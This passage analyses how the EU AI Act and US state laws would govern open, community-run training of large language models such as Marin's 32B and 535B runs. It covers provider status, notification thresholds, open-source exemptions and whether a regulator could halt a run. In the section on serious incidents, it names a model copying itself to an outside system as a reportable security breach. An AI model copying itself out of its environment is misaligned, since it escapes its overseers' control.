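Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider. This is the person or organization that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act. A provider can be based anywhere in the world.

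When a consortium has a model built and releases it, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case, and the consortium itself may be the provider. If BigScience released BLOOM today, Hugging Face would probably be the provider because it coordinated the work. Just hosting someone else's model would not make Hugging Face the provider.

Open Athena fits the definition well for the 535B model, but it's harder to say who fits it for Marin's 32B model. That run began at Stanford on Google's chips, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face under the Marin community's name. In the model card, Marin calls itself "a collaborative effort", which is accurate but doesn't identify a legal person.

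A community project might fall outside the Act, which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. But the project would struggle to claim this exemption if its license let anyone use the model for any purpose, as open-source licenses generally do.

A community project might also fall outside the Act because a model reaches the market only if somebody supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A free release can still be commercial, but it is unclear whether a charity's release of a model trained on donated computers would be. The European Commission says in a footnote that it raised the limit to 10²³ FLOP from an earlier proposal partly because some smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But this doesn't exempt non-profits above the limit. No court seems to have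 decided whether a charity's release like this is commercial. If it isn't, the model might fall outside the Act even above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When do the duties begin?

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet the Commission considers a model's life to begin when its large pretraining run starts, and it expects developers of the biggest models to notify it before training ends. A closed company could argue that the exclusion protects it until release.

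An open project has less room for this argument. According to the European Commission, a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository, and later training by the same developer doesn't create a new model. Marin's 535B run, planned for 80 days, would have passed 10²³ FLOP after about three days. A commercial project that published a checkpoint then could have had duties for the remaining 77 days. This is an inference from the guidelines, and no court seems to have tested it. If it is right, releasing checkpoints late would also postpone some legal duties.

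Someone who continues a paused run may become a provider too. The Commission's rough test is whether the newcomer uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. In the imaginary run that stopped at 60% of 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider who finished the training would add two thirds as much computing as the checkpoint had used, and would probably become the provider of the result. An outsider who ran only a cooldown, at a tenth of the full run, would add about 17% and probably would not. The way to get a usable model from someone else's checkpoint with the least computing may therefore bring no provider's duties, unless the Commission found that the cooldown had significantly changed what the model could do.

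### What open-source models escape

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training data, and cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

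If the Act covers the 535B model, these are Open Athena's main duties once the weights are available in Europe. The data summary should be easy for a project that already publishes its data, though it has to follow an official template. Open Athena doesn't have to notify the Commission about the model, test it for danger or report serious incidents.

To qualify for this relief, a project must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, charge nothing for access, and use a license that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The European Commission allows a project to verify who its users are, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly and uses their personal data only for security. A project may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. It could therefore still qualify with a gate like the one Hugging Face built during the GPT-4chan dispute.

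However, a more cautious release can bring more paperwork. A project that first offered its model only through a monitored service, as Thinking Machines Lab recommends, would not yet qualify for the lighter paperwork because it would not have published the weights.

Marin is an American project, and below 10²⁵ FLOP it is exempt from appointing a representative in the EU, so nobody there has to answer for it. Above that level, it would need a representative with a copy of its documentation. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, they must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why.

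### Duties above 10²⁵ FLOP

Open-source developers lose this relief if their model poses systemic risk, the danger that the most capable models could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Lawmakers excused open-source developers from paperwork because openness already gives outsiders much of the same information. That reasoning doesn't extend to testing, because publishing a model's weights doesn't show that anyone has checked whether it is dangerous.

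Providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattacks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay

Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed 10²⁵ FLOP or will do so. The Commission expects a developer to estimate the total before the run starts, because it needs the same information to plan the run. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Providers file notices and incident reports through the official platform, EU SEND, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

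A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and poses no systemic risk. It has to produce evidence, such as forecast test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Marin's published forecasts would be useful evidence. The provider can't rely on its safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage the risk.

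The Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. If Marin published an alarming test score, the Commission could consider designation at 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP. The duties would begin when the Commission informed the provider.

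An alarming score alone would probably not be a serious incident. The definition covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office adds serious security breaches, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself to an outside system. A project that found a dangerous ability before anyone had used it might therefore have no serious incident to report, and would have to rely on voluntary channels.

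### Can the Commission stop a run?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, evaluate it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million, which would include most non-profits.

Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the supply of a model, or withdraw or recall it. These requests are stronger than ordinary ones because a provider that refuses can be fined. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes them as orders. Even an order would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

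None of these powers expressly includes halting a training run. The Commission counts the pretraining run as part of the model's life, so it could argue that a pause is a way to reduce risk. A provider could reply that a model still in training hasn't reached the market. The Commission's case would be stronger against an open project that had already published a checkpoint, but whether it would succeed is unsettled.

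The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law kept the duties for general-purpose models and didn't delay them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Osborne Clarke's copy still includes the 10²⁵ limit, the two-week notice, the open-source relief and the incident rule. The amendments also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. If Open Athena offered a chatbot based on Marin, it would answer to that office instead of a national regulator.

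The amendments also account for developers having less control after an open release. They ban AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, and require some developers to correct misuse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its preamble that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the developer distributed the system, for example through open-source release. The duties for systemic-risk models include no similar allowance.

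### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or start a run intended to exceed that amount. According to Rahman, the law requires transparency and incident reporting, prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing such risks who report a catastrophic danger. A volunteer who raised the alarm on Discord would probably not be covered, because the protection is for employees.

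SB 53's heaviest duties and its civil penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A non-profit below that threshold that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't face the $1 million penalty for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law imposes duties for Marin's 535B run, and neither creates a procedure for ordering a developer to stop training.

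Federal rules require less. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and disclose their safety practices. Proposals to let the federal government block dangerous models or runs had not become law by early December 2026. Rahman cites a 2025 proposal from outside government for an international agreement that would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such an agreement would have made Marin's 535B run illegal.

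### Who would receive an order to stop?

Suppose a court or regulator had the power to halt the 535B run. The table shows how the people and organizations involved fit the EU's definition of a provider.

| Possible recipient | Part in the run | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Open Athena | Announced the run and employs the engineers | Probably the provider |
| Stanford University | Marin began there | Probably none for this run |
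| Huang Foundation | Donated the computing power | Not a provider, unless it had the model built for itself and released it |
| CoreWeave | Runs the machines | Not a provider |
| Hugging Face | Hosts Marin's published weights | Not a provider of models that others upload |
| Individual maintainers | Write code and review changes | Not providers, unless they release the model in their own names |

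An order to Open Athena would be enough if Open Athena complied. If it refused, the authorities would want to order the cloud company, CoreWeave, to act. But the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models are aimed at providers, so an order to a cloud company would need another legal basis.

Individual maintainers face more legal risk in a smaller project. The Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons, so someone who trained a model alone and uploaded it could be the provider. In a project as small as Marin's 32B run, a regulator might find the engineer in charge more easily than whoever was legally responsible. But being able to switch off the run would not make the engineer the provider, especially if they were acting for an employer.

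### When there is no legal entity

Some projects have no company, charity or university behind them. The EU's definition of a provider includes any "other body", and the Commission accepts that a collaborative could qualify. The Commission hasn't explained whom it would notify or how it would fine a group that has no bank account. Usually a person or organization registers the group's accounts and announces its releases, and the Commission would probably treat them as the coordinator.

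American courts have faced a similar problem with cryptocurrency groups. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, an online group that ran a trading service through smart contracts, to pay about $640,000 and take down its website. The court treated the group as an unincorporated association that a regulator could sue. Nobody appeared in court to defend the group, so the case is a weak precedent. In 2024 another federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that the organization behind Lido was a general partnership and some of its large investors were partners. Partners can be personally liable for a partnership's debts.

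These cases suggest that avoiding a legal entity may expose a project's members to liability instead of protecting them. The partnership theory requires a business run for profit, so it fits Covenant-72B's paid peers better than people who help Marin without pay. Even then, a peer that supplied chips for one week is much harder to call a partner than the team that ran the validator. No court or regulator seems to have drawn that line for a training run.

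The hardest case would be a network without an owning team, like the "headless" subnets that Steeves predicted for Bittensor. A court could order the members it identified to disconnect their machines, but pseudonymous members in other countries might never receive the order.
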